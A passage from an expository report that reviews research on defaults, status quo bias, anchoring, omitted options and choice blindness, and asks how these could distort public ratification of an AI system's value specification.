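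The method assumes that the people facing each default are alike, which Goldin and Reck call frame exogeneity. Random assignment would ensure this, but Madrian and Shea compared similar recruits from successive years. The method also assumes that the default changes what people choose without changing what they want, and that a choice someone makes under both defaults reflects a real preference. If ratifiers take an AI's default as advice, the method would class them as swayed even though they may have good reason to follow it.

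The formula also assumes frame monotonicity, which means that a default never pushes anyone towards the opposite choice. Suppose 10% of the employees had always done the opposite of the company's default. The observed enrolment rates of 86% and 37% would then mean that 27% always joined, 4% never joined and 59% followed the default. Of the consistent choosers, 87% (27/31) would want to join, not the 73% that the formula gives. Few employees are likely to defy a default this way, but people who distrust AI might well reject a clause because an AI proposed it.

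Consistent choosers may not be typical of everyone else either. The table shows that defaults swayed far more of the lowest-paid employees, and that the consistent choosers among them were much less keen to join. Applying the 73% figure to the whole company would probably overstate how many employees wanted to save. Without an assumption about the people who were swayed, the true figure could be anywhere from 37% to 86%. Goldin and Reck stress that narrowing this range requires evidence on how people's preferences relate to how easily defaults sway them.

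An ordinary ratification measures only p1, the share of people who accept a value when it is the default. The same p1 can occur whether most or few of the people unaffected by the default prefer that value. Suppose 90% of people accept a weight of 0.7 when it is the default. If 40% would still choose 0.7 when the default is 0.3, then 80% of the people who choose the same weight under either default want 0.7. If only 5% would, the figure is 33%.

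### Where doing nothing counts as approval

The evidence from pensions and organ donation applies most directly when silence counts as assent or when people are given a pre-filled draft, because in both cases the AI's text stands if they do nothing. If everyone must vote, no one can accept the text by doing nothing, and the closest evidence is the questionnaire that Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave to students.

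| Form of ratification | What happens if a person does nothing | Closest evidence | Gap between defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence as assent | The proposal counts as approved | Joining the pension plan, Madrian and Shea | 49 points |
| Pre-filled draft | The AI's wording stays | The 3% contribution rate, Madrian and Shea | 61 points |
| Required vote | Not possible, since everyone must answer | Classroom questionnaire, Samuelson and Zeckhauser | About 17 points |

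These gaps come from different people making different decisions, so the contrast can't all be due to inaction. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, the gap was 40 percentage points even though people could change their answer with a click. Even when a vote is required, ratifiers can still see the proposal as a recommendation or as the status quo. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that these two features predicted larger default effects, while the effort of switching did not.

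Most real votes are voluntary, so the rules determine how not voting affects the result. Under a simple majority of votes cast, non-voters leave the decision to others. If the proposal needs support from half of all eligible voters, not voting is in effect a vote to refuse. If the organiser counts silence as assent, it is in effect a vote to accept.

### Which option counts as the status quo

Status quo bias can help or hurt a proposal. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's equations imply that any proposal with between about 40% and 60% support when voters see neither option as the status quo would pass if they saw it as the status quo and fail if they saw its only rival as the status quo.

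If an AI already runs on an older specification, ratifiers will probably see a new draft as a change, and status quo bias will favour refusal. If the AI has already run on the new draft for a six-month trial, refusal becomes the change, and the bias favours approval. In a society where no AI yet has such a role, the status quo may be that people and their institutions make these decisions themselves, which would count against any specification. An organiser may be able to choose which option is described as the status quo. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which arbitrarily labelling a policy the status quo made it more attractive. The same text could therefore win more votes when presented as "keep the values your assistant already uses" than as "adopt these values".

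Voters approved 94% of new constitutions in Elkins and Hudson's record, even though most of these replaced existing arrangements. Either status quo bias was too weak to matter in those votes, or voters regarded the old order as already finished. The narrower margins on Swiss and Australian amendments look more like an effect of status quo bias, though many other explanations are possible.

In pensions and organ donation, the default is usually also the status quo, since a person who does nothing stays as they are. The two can differ when an organisation replaces an existing specification with a new one unless people object. The new text is then the default, even though status quo bias favours the old one. Jachimowicz and colleagues' findings suggest that such a default would be weaker than most, but any attachment to the old values could lead people to object only if they noticed the change.

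After the first ratification, the approved text becomes the status quo, and ratifiers may also see it as their own choice. Samuelson and Zeckhauser tested a similar situation. They asked students to choose an airline's fleet for one year and then for the next, when the economic forecast had changed and switching was free. When the forecast was bad, 43% of students choosing for the first time picked the larger fleet, compared with 57% of those who had just chosen for a good year. The groups had only 23 and 28 students, so the difference could be chance. If it is real, people may keep a clause after the reasons for it no longer apply. This would give the specification some protection against an AI that keeps proposing amendments, but it would also protect the drafter's original mistakes.

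### Stakes, effort and prior views

High stakes do not remove default effects. Retirement savings matter a great deal to employees, yet Madrian and Shea mention one company where 80% of employees were still at the default contribution rate two years after automatic enrolment began. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected status quo bias to be stronger in real decisions than in their questionnaire, because habit and past commitments add to it. An AI's values could matter far more than a pension, but each ratifier has only one vote among millions, so they have less reason to study a specification than an employee has to check their own savings.

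It is unclear whether defaults are stronger when opting out takes more effort. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that they were, but their studies didn't include cases like Chile's, where people once needed a notarised statement to opt out of organ donation. Refusing a default can also mean losing money. In Britain, the minimum pension contribution under automatic enrolment rose from 2% of income to 5% and then 8%, without significantly more people opting out. Choi and colleagues point out that opting out also meant giving up an employer contribution, which rose from 1% to 3%. British employees may have stayed in because they had more to lose by leaving. If refusing a specification meant losing access to a useful AI, a low refusal rate would be just as hard to interpret.

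Objecting to a value specification takes a different kind of effort from opting out of a pension. Filling in an objection form might take a minute, but a ratifier first has to read the clause, work out what the AI would do under it and think of something better. Most of this work would remain even if objecting took a single click.

Prior views probably matter most. Nearly a third of Dutch adults actively refused organ donation, which they evidently had views about. This fits Samuelson and Zeckhauser's finding that strong preferences weaken the bias. For the unfamiliar number in clause 4, the most relevant figure in this research may be the 3% pension contribution rate, which 4.4% of employees chose for themselves and 65.1% accepted when the company chose it for them.

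## Does seeing a full draft first shift the judgement?

A default works because people can leave it in place, but anchoring can also affect people who write their own answer. A ratifier who replaces the AI's 0.7 with another number may still have chosen differently than they would have without the draft. Nearly all the evidence comes from numerical questions, so it applies most directly to the weight in clause 4 and the threshold in clause 5.

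### How researchers score the effect

Most anchoring experiments follow Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune study, in which people first compared a quantity with a given number and then estimated it. Researchers usually tell people that the number is random so that they have no reason to treat it as a hint, as Mussweiler, Englich and Strack explain in their textbook chapter *Anchoring effect*.

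A simple score, which Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed in 1995, compares how far the answers moved with how far apart the anchors were:

anchoring index = (answer after high anchor − answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The wheel's anchors of 10 and 65 produced median answers of 25 and 45, so the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. It would be 0 if people ignored the anchors and 1 if their answers differed by as much as the anchors did. It was about 0.24 for Samuelson and Zeckhauser's water commissioners, whose anchor was the previous allocation.

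Researchers who pool many experiments usually report d, as in the research on defaults, or a similar measure called Hedges' g. Both express the shift in standard deviations, so its size is relative to how much people ordinarily disagree. If people nearly agree on a question, d or g can be large even when the shift covers only a small part of the distance between the anchors.

### Why an earlier number changes the answer

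Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring by proposing that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. Suppose a ratifier thinks any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 would be reasonable for clause 4. They would come down from an anchor of 0.7 and stop at 0.6, the first acceptable value, or go up from 0.3 and stop at 0.4. Mussweiler and colleagues object that this can't explain the effect of plausible anchors, because someone who already finds 0.7 acceptable has no reason to adjust. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) found no evidence in preregistered research for the model's prediction that people adjust in one direction from an anchor.

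People may also stop adjusting early because a big change feels extreme. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) reports seven studies with 5,279 participants. In one of them, people were less likely to move at least six units from the anchor when the limit was six than when it was 15. The cues to what counted as extreme came from a digit of each participant's phone number, so people could see that the cues were arbitrary. An editing form that let ratifiers change the AI's weight by at most 0.2 might discourage them from changing it by the full 0.2.

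Mussweiler and Strack favour an explanation based on memory, called selective accessibility. To decide whether the weight should be 0.7, a ratifier considers that it might be right and thinks of reasons to support it. One reason might be that people in fifty years will be only a little richer and better able to cope with a flood. Those reasons are still in mind when the ratifier settles on a number. This would explain why the effect can last a week, and why it shrinks when the two questions concern different things, such as the height and then the width of the Brandenburg Gate.

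According to Frederick and Mochon's theory of scale distortion, an anchor changes how people translate their beliefs into numbers, but not the beliefs themselves. Two ratifiers who care equally about future generations might write different numbers, such as 0.6 after reading 0.7 and 0.4 after reading 0.3. The AI would act on the numbers, so it would treat the two ratifiers differently.

Lee and Morewedge argued in 2022 that an anchor can shift noisier judgements further, because a person with a vaguer idea of a quantity finds more values plausible. If the ratifier who accepted anything from 0.4 to 0.6 had a firmer view and accepted only 0.45 to 0.55, drafts of 0.3 and 0.7 would leave their answers 0.1 apart instead of 0.2.

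The last explanation is that people reasonably take the number as information. Mussweiler and colleagues describe an experiment in which estate agents valued a house from a ten-page booklet that gave the asking price as either $65,900 or $83,900. The agents' valuations moved towards whichever price they saw. Sellers usually know something about their house, so this was not obviously a mistake. But this explanation can't account for everything, because numbers that carry no information also have an effect. In one study, asking people about an age of 140 raised their estimates of Gandhi's age at death.

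How worrying a shift is depends on which explanation is right. If a ratifier moves towards 0.7 because they think the AI probably knows something, they have changed their mind for a reason. But if the draft has only distorted how they use the scale, the number they write no longer expresses what they think.

### What strengthens and weakens anchoring

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* (Schley and Weingarten, *Management Science*) pooled 2,601 results and found an average effect of g = 0.825. If answers follow a bell curve, this means the typical answer in a high-anchor group is higher than about 80% of answers in a low-anchor group. The effect stayed large after extensive corrections for publication bias. But about 94% of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average doesn't reliably predict the effect in any particular case.

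Anchoring was weaker or absent when the number was random, when it measured a different dimension from the one being estimated, or when people saw it only incidentally. In one older experiment with incidental numbers, people who copied out five pages of numbers around 4,500 then gave higher estimates of how many students at their university would get cancer. Such findings have replicated poorly. Replication Index reports that a replication of another experiment on incidental numbers found an effect of only d = 0.04. Incidental numbers in a specification, such as page numbers, should therefore have little effect on the person ratifying it.

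Published studies that differ in one respect usually differ in others, which weakens comparisons between them. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* therefore reports a preregistered experiment that varied many conditions at once among 1,968 people. Anchoring was stronger when people had other things to keep in mind and when the anchor was more extreme. It was weaker when the anchor carried less information about the answer, when people received help resisting it, and among those who felt they knew more about the subject.

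The two projects found different effects of incentives. Anchoring was weaker in the published studies that gave people an incentive to be accurate, but incentives made little or no difference in the metastudy. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier paper that combined both projects, reports the same conflict. The metastudy is better evidence of cause and effect, and it fits Tversky and Kahneman's finding that payment didn't reduce anchoring. Other experiments suggest that wanting to be accurate makes people move further from an anchor, but only when they are sure which way to adjust. Most ratifiers who suspected that 0.7 was wrong would not know whether it was too high or too low, so telling them how much depends on their answer might not help much.

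The metastudy's results fit the adjustment and noise explanations best and selective accessibility less well. But Röseler and colleagues found evidence against the usual version of adjustment, so the mechanism behind anchoring is still unsettled.

According to *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, researchers do not have a way of identifying people who resist anchors, so an organisation could not select ratifiers for that resistance.

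### Prices, prison sentences and moral dilemmas

The price someone will pay for a good is a closer comparison to a weight on future harms than an estimate of African countries in the UN is, because the estimate has a correct answer and the weight may not. In 2003 Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec had business students write down the last two digits of their social security number and say whether they would pay that many dollars for various goods. Students whose digits were in the highest fifth then offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the lowest fifth.

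Later studies of this kind found smaller and less consistent effects. The average effect across 53 of them was moderate, and it was larger when the anchor was not random. In one large experiment, a random price did not change how much money people wanted for a bottle of wine. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, could not trace the inconsistency to differences in procedure, but their replications and the earlier data together suggested that the effect is generally robust. Anchors probably influence what people say they want, but by less than the keyboard bids imply.

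Criminal sentencing is even closer to a value judgement, because a judge has to express how much punishment someone deserves as a number of months. Mussweiler and colleagues report a study of trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience. All considered the same case, in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who heard a demand for 34 months gave sentences almost eight months longer than those who heard a demand for 12. The anchoring index was about 0.36, the same as for the wheel of fortune. Inexperienced law students showed a similar effect.

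*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues) pooled 93 results from 29 studies of criminal sentences and damages, with 8,549 participants. Judgements differed by d = 0.58 between people who saw an anchor and people who saw none, and by d = 0.91 between people who saw a high anchor and people who saw a low one. Publication bias probably inflated both figures, and correcting for it reduced them to 0.40 and 0.62.

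Several of their comparisons matter for a specification:

| Condition | Anchor compared with none (d) | High anchor compared with low (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Legal professionals, including law students | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Irrelevant anchor | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Anchor proposed by one side | 0.57 | 1.08 |
| Relevant anchor, such as awards in similar cases | 0.59 | 0.65 (two results) |
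| Answer has fixed limits | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Answer has no fixed limits | 0.54 | 1.07 |

None of these differences was statistically significant at the usual level. Training may help a little, but professionals were clearly still affected. Fixed limits did not remove the effect either, so requiring a weight to lie between 0 and 1 does not protect against it. Compared with having no anchor, irrelevant numbers moved legal decisions almost as much as relevant ones did, which suggests that people do not follow numbers only when they have good reason to. This fits poorly with the metastudy, where less informative anchors had less influence, although the legal categories are crude and some contain few results.

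Research on damages awards also offers some support for scale distortion. Bystranowski and colleagues cite research in which a larger demand from the injured person raised the award without changing jurors' views of how badly the person was hurt. They also describe a model in which jurors largely agree on how outrageous some conduct was and how severely to punish it, but disagree widely about the dollar amount. Ratifiers could likewise share a rough sense of how much future people matter but have no settled way to express it as a number such as 0.5 or 0.7.

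Few papers directly test anchoring in moral judgement, and they show less than their titles might suggest. Brand and Oaksford, in *The Effect of Probability Anchors on Moral Decision Making*, gave 225 people moral dilemmas in which harming one person could save others. In one, a hospital attendant could divert poisonous fumes from a room with five patients to a room with one. Participants read that the fumes in the first room had a 50% chance of reaching a lethal level within ten minutes. They then learned that five, ten or fifteen minutes had passed, and rated diverting the fumes on a scale from forbidden to obligatory. Their ratings changed with the time that had passed. A second experiment, which told 70 people the chances of success directly, had a similar result.

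But Brand and Oaksford kept the anchor at 50% and changed the facts, and the chance of saving five people is a good reason to judge an action differently. A test of anchoring would keep the facts fixed and show different groups different numbers, as the sentencing studies did.

### The weight and the threshold

If the index of 0.36 from the wheel and the judges held for clause 4, ratifiers who saw a draft weight of 0.7 would choose weights about 0.14 higher than those who saw 0.3. For the sea wall that would prevent $100 million of damage, this would change the amount worth spending by $14 million. The number in clause 5 could shift much more, because people may think about small risks in multiples. Drafts of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 differ by a factor of 100. If the same index applied to multiples, the answers would differ by a factor of about five.

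In a yes-or-no vote nobody writes a number, but a shift of this size can still decide the result. Suppose a ratifier who had never seen a draft would choose 0.5 and would accept anything within 0.15 of that. They ought to refuse both 0.3 and 0.7. If reading 0.7 moves their own answer 36% of the way towards it, to 0.572, the proposal is now only 0.128 away and they accept it. Reading 0.3 moves them to 0.428, and they accept that too. In general:

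furthest acceptable proposal = tolerance / (1 − anchoring index)

Here that is 0.15 / 0.64, or about 0.23 in either direction. An anchoring effect of ordinary size therefore widens the range of drafts this person will approve by about 56%. This directly raises counterfactual acceptance, even if the person feels no less strict. The calculation is an inference that assumes their tolerance stays the same and that an index from estimates and sentences also applies to votes.

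An AI's draft has two of the features that go with strong anchoring. Its number is on the scale that the ratifier has to use, and it seems informative. The second feature can also make it sensible to move towards the number. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, notes that starting from a given number can mislead people when the number is a weak guide or when they adjust too little. But a draft from an AI that has studied thousands of people's considered views might be a very good guide.

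How far a ratifier should move depends on how wrong each party is likely to be. If the errors are independent and neither party leans in a known direction, the best weight to put on the AI's number is:

own error² / (own error² + AI's error²)

Suppose a ratifier would choose 0.4 without help, the AI proposes 0.7, and the ratifier's unaided guesses typically differ by 0.2 from what they would choose after full consideration. If the AI's proposals typically differ from that considered choice by 0.1, the ratifier should move 80% of the way to 0.7 and settle on 0.64. If the AI's proposals typically differ by 0.4, the ratifier should move only 20% of the way, to 0.46. A movement of 36% would be too small in the first case and too large in the second, so an anchoring index alone can't show whether a draft misled anyone.

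People often give good advice too little weight. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (Soll, Palley and Rader, 2022) summarises research in which people favoured their own estimates and would have been more accurate if they had listened more. The order matters, however, and these people had their own estimates before they saw the advice.

Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, compared people who made an estimate before seeing advice with people who saw the advice first. Across five studies, those who saw it first gave fewer answers close to the advice, because they tended to adjust away from it. This is an exception to the usual anchoring pattern, in which answers move towards whatever people see first. But according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, people who judged first were more accurate and less influenced by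 bad advice, and they did not push away from good advice. Both groups did better than people who received no advice. Hiding the AI's view altogether could therefore make ratifiers' answers worse, while showing it before they have thought about the question makes it harder for them to use it well.

The wording of a request can cause the same problem. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, found that people asking for a number mentioned their own between 20% and 50% of the time, which makes it difficult for an adviser to reach an independent judgement. An organisation that asks the public to ratify a finished draft always includes its own answer in the request.

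### What a complete-looking list leaves out

A draft can also affect which subjects people think about, and so whether they notice that the invented specification leaves out topics such as privacy and animals.

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment on why cars fail to start, described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). Students saw a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, and estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Two other groups saw diagrams with three of the named branches missing and were told that the list probably did not cover every possibility.

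These students moved most of the missing branches' share to the branches they could see. If they had allowed for what was missing, they would have moved all of it to "other". The researchers later repeated the test on professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience.

| Group | "Other" with the full diagram | Correct "other" with branches missing | What people gave |
|---|---|---|---|
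| Students, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to missing branches as the students, but the figures suggest that expertise helped a little more than that. With the same branches missing, students moved about 16% of the missing share to "other" and mechanics about 41%. Both percentages are imprecise because only 29 students and 16 mechanics saw that diagram. A later test, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not allow fully for the omissions.

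In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail at all. Similarly, someone ratifying a specification might read a short list of safeguards and conclude that there is less to guard against. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), the original research paper, also reports that splitting one branch into two made its contents seem more important. An AI that gave honesty three clauses and personal freedom only one could make honesty seem more important without assigning either a weight.

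Some of this may be reasonable. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*. People may fail to think of the missing causes, or they may be unsure where one category ends and file a missing cause under a branch they can see. They may also trust that whoever drew the diagram included everything important. That trust would be reasonable if the drafter were competent and honest, but a ratifier who relies on it can't also check what the drafter left out.

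Omissions could be easier or harder to spot in ratification than in the experiment. People care more about their values than about ignition faults, and campaigners for animals would certainly notice a text that ignored animals. But the students had a line marked "other" and an explicit hint that the list was incomplete, and a specification normally has neither. If a specification left out 40% of what its ratifiers cared about, and they noticed missing values no better than the students and mechanics noticed missing faults, they would think only 6% to 16% was missing.

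## Do people notice when stated principles are not their own?

Ratifiers can object to a clause only if they notice that it differs from what they think. The fault-tree experiments tested whether people notice what a text leaves out. Choice blindness is the failure to notice that an answer presented as one's own is not the one given. Research on it tests whether people notice when a statement in front of them contradicts their own view.

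### A questionnaire that reversed its own statements

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, recruited 160 people walking through a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One group of 81 rated general principles, such as whether protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The other 79 rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether to forbid the government from monitoring e-mail on a large scale to fight crime.

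The researchers borrowed their method from stage magic. Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper that covered reversed versions of them. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, exposing the reversed versions. Participants then turned back to the first page, read three of their answers aloud and explained them. Their ratings were unchanged, but two of the three statements now had the opposite meaning. Someone who had given 8 to forbidding surveillance now seemed to have given 8 to permitting it. To avoid misunderstandings, the experimenter summed up each answer aloud before asking for reasons.

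Participants immediately noticed 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed issues. After the researchers explained the trick, some participants said they had felt something was wrong, which raised the totals to 44% and 50%. In all, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Those who noticed a problem nearly always blamed themselves, saying they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

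Hall and colleagues traced the gap between 34% and 49% to politically active participants, who noticed more of the reversals when the statements concerned current issues. Once the researchers allowed for this, abstractness made no difference. The gap therefore doesn't show that abstract principles are easier to reverse unnoticed, which would be a problem for a value specification.

Many participants also defended the reversed view. Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations and judged which side each speaker was on. All three agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. The raters' scores correlated at least as strongly with the reversed answers (0.71) as with unaltered answers (0.59). Someone who ratifies a clause and gives good reasons for it may therefore have thought of those reasons only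 after reading it.

People were more likely to notice the reversal of a statement they had strongly agreed or disagreed with. The correlation was 0.25 for principles and 0.45 for current issues. Even so, participants missed 31% of the reversals of statements they had rated 1 or 9. How strong they considered their moral opinions in general did not predict whether they noticed.

These two findings are compatible because the ratings measured different things. Participants rated their conviction once, for morality as a whole, but rated their agreement with each statement separately. Someone with strong moral opinions may still have no firm view on e-mail surveillance. The trick also changed strong answers more, turning a 9 into the equivalent of a 1 but a 6 only into a 4. Hall and colleagues point out that the link between agreement and detection might disappear if every answer had moved by the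 same distance. If their results carry over to ratification, an organisation could not find reliable judges by asking who has strong moral convictions, but it might learn something by asking how strongly people feel about each clause.

Hall and colleagues were reluctant to conclude that opinions people can lose in minutes were never real, because this would imply that half of Swedes had no real views on the most prominent moral issues of the day. Blaming the rating scale would similarly cast doubt on thousands of other surveys that use the same kind of scale. Hall and colleagues also suggest, more charitably, that people are open to changing their minds on hard questions and that the trick led them to persuade themselves with their own arguments.

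### Replications in other countries

Later experiments confirmed that people miss many altered answers, but the share they catch varies widely.

*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies done in Argentina just before the 2015 presidential election. In the first, magicians acting as researchers interviewed 56 people in Buenos Aires about political issues and reversed some of their answers. The second, a much larger online version, altered 4,848 answers and asked people whether they wanted to change them. *Depolarizing American voters* reports two experiments in the United States, one using a paper trick and the other using a procedure that relied less on magic. *Self-delivered misinformation* describes a further test with a questionnaire of statements.

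| Experiment | Altered answers noticed or corrected at the time |
|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues, principles | 34% |
| Hall and colleagues, current issues | 49% |
| Rieznik and colleagues, face to face | 40% |
| Rieznik and colleagues, online | 45% |
| *Depolarizing American voters*, paper trick | 12% |
| *Depolarizing American voters*, second experiment | 41% |
| *Self-delivered misinformation* | 61% |

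The online figure from Argentina is slightly too high, because people also asked to change about 7% of the answers that nobody had altered. The two American figures are hard to compare because the experiments differed in several ways. One possible reason for the gap is that people know computers malfunction, but don't expect answers on a paper form to change. When they see their own handwriting, they may conclude that the answers reflect their views.

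The Argentine data also show which opinions are hardest to reverse. Supporters of the government were better than its opponents at noticing altered answers about welfare and the distribution of wealth, which were central to their case. Opponents were better at noticing altered answers about corruption. When people had weak views on a statement, they noticed about a quarter of the alterations.

An earlier Swedish experiment reported that altering people's answers could change how they intended to vote. None of the 56 people in Buenos Aires changed their vote, even after interviewers told them their answers placed them on the other side. Some said their feelings ruled out voting for the other party, and others said the questions had missed the point. People may therefore accept individual statements that misreport their views but still refuse a package they strongly dislike.

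### Whether undetected means unnoticed

All these percentages depend on people speaking up, and someone who notices a problem may not say so. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), Taya, Gupta and colleagues had 32 people in Singapore choose the more attractive of two faces, then sometimes showed them the other face as if they had chosen it. Participants objected to only 17% of the swaps at the time. But by the end of a questionnaire that asked whether they had noticed any problems, 75% of participants had reported the swaps at least once. Taya and colleagues caution that some of the later reports may have been guesses.

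*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest challenge to the claim that people don't notice when their choices are swapped. In the study, 64 people chose between photographs or faces on a computer, and were sometimes shown the image they had rejected as if they had chosen it. The researchers measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Pupils widened after swaps whether or not people mentioned them. After the experiment, participants looked at all the pairs and picked out the ones they thought had been swapped. They correctly identified 135 of the 206 swaps they had not reported (about 66%). Of the ten people in the photograph experiment who had never objected, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. One participant was heard to say "Huh? I did not choose that", and then gave reasons for the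 choice anyway.

Grassi and colleagues did not test statements, so their result doesn't show that people also notice two-thirds of the reversals they don't report in moral questionnaires. The share noticed was 83% for colour photographs but only 29% for black-and-white faces, which are harder to remember. Grassi and colleagues do expect people to keep quiet in experiments like the one in the park too, perhaps because objecting would mean accusing the experimenter of a mistake. But Hall and colleagues had tried to make corrections easy, and thought their participants' surprise at the end was genuine.

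In a study by Rieznik and colleagues, participants who let an altered answer stand rated their confidence in it at an average of 74 out of 100, compared with 80 for unaltered answers of similar strength. They seem to have had some doubt without acting on it.

The organiser of a vote receives the same approval from someone who missed a discrepancy and someone who noticed but said nothing. But the first person needs a record of what they said before, while the second needs an easy and socially acceptable way to object.

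### People who rate AI responses

Choice blindness also affects a task that companies already use to teach AI systems what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators choose the better of two AI responses, and developers train a model to produce responses like the chosen ones. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people online to choose between the responses in 20 pairs each. After some choices, a new page showed the chosen response and asked them to justify their choice. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected response, under a heading that identified it as their choice.

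Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none of their four. One participant had chosen an answer that explained how Lucifer came to share the name "morning star" with the planet Venus. The answer that replaced it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The justifications suggest that fewer people were fooled than the 91% implies. Only 21% of the justifications drew on the swapped response. Another 34.5% matched the response the person had originally chosen, 35.5% were too vague to trace, and 9% pointed out the swap. Language models did the initial sorting, so these shares are less certain than the main result. Wu argues that noticing the swap without saying so makes no practical difference here, because the company records the same label either way.

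A sample of 50 people is large enough to show that most swaps passed without objection. Wu's 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94% treats the 200 swaps as independent, although each person contributed four. Counting each person as a single observation would widen the interval only to about 80% to 96%. The sample is too small to compare different kinds of people, and it can't show how professional annotators would perform. The page also hid the other response, whereas real annotation software often shows both.

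The annotators may not have cared much about their choices either. They agreed with the existing labels for the same pairs only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Few people have firm views about which of two chatbot answers on Lucifer is better, so the result is better evidence about unfamiliar numbers and technical clauses than about principles like honesty.

Such errors can be hard to find later. Wu reversed some of the labels used to train reward models, the models that predict which responses people prefer. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on a standard test by less than one percentage point. The gap between the scores for better and worse responses halved at about 16% reversed labels for one model and 33% for another, but accuracy had still fallen only slightly.

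### When approval seems to confirm the proposal

An AI's answer can replace the one people would have given, even if nobody deceives them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran an experiment in which 410 annotators produced more than 7,000 annotations. The main task was to read extracts from community conversations in New York about health and Covid-19 vaccination, and mark which of 20 themes each contained. These judgements are subjective, and annotators working alone often disagreed.

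Some annotators worked without help. Others saw themes that the language model GPT-4 had suggested, shown as a plain list, as a list labelled as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form. In each condition, five people read each of the 200 extracts, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, it chose between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions were presented. Openly naming the AI as the source did not prevent the shift. The number of extracts labelled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from four to 19. An analyst using the labels made with suggestions would have concluded that data was a common motive in people's decisions about vaccines rather than a rare one.

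Annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per extract compared with 54 seconds without them, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. They also felt more confident in their answers with the suggestions, whereas the altered answers in Argentina had slightly lowered people's confidence, so low confidence isn't a reliable sign of outside influence.

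Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against each set of human labels. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system finds more of the right themes and adds fewer wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. Its answers were the same in both cases, so the score rose only because the second group's labels were closer to them. The score of another model, Llama 3.1, rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79.

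Ratification carries the same danger. An organisation might report that people agreed with 84% of an AI's clauses and conclude that the AI understood their values, when most of that agreement came from reading the proposal. A simple formula separates the two:

agreement after seeing the proposal = a + (1 − a) × s

Here a is the share of the AI's answers that people would have given without seeing them, and s is the share of its other answers that people adopt after seeing them. The formula holds only if nobody abandons an answer they already shared with the AI. In the experiment, a was 40% and agreement rose to about 84%, so s was about 73%. The table applies the same s to three hypothetical AIs.

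| Answers people would have given unaided | Agreement after seeing the proposal |
|---|---|
| 10% | 76% |
| 40% | 84% |
| 90% | 97% |

An 80-percentage-point difference between the best and worst AI shrinks to about 21 points. People would probably reject more of a bad AI's suggestions, which would widen the gap again, but the final agreement alone doesn't show by how much.

Agreement among the annotators rose too. The five unanimously chose 8% of GPT-4's themes when working alone and 38% when the form highlighted them in advance. This agreement, which researchers usually take as a sign that labels are reliable, came partly from all five seeing the same suggestions. A near-unanimous vote on a specification could have the same cause.

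Some of the movement may have been an improvement. The unaided annotators were not experts, and a suggestion can help a tired reader notice a theme they missed. But GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more than either agreed with the unaided majority, which suggests that the models interpreted some themes differently from people. Schroeder and colleagues argue that researchers who rely on assisted labels need reason to believe that the AI's interpretation is better.

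The annotators were labelling other people's remarks, and people may defend their own values more firmly. The annotators also saw the suggestions before recording their own views, which leaves people more open to bad advice.

### Philosophers and the order of examples

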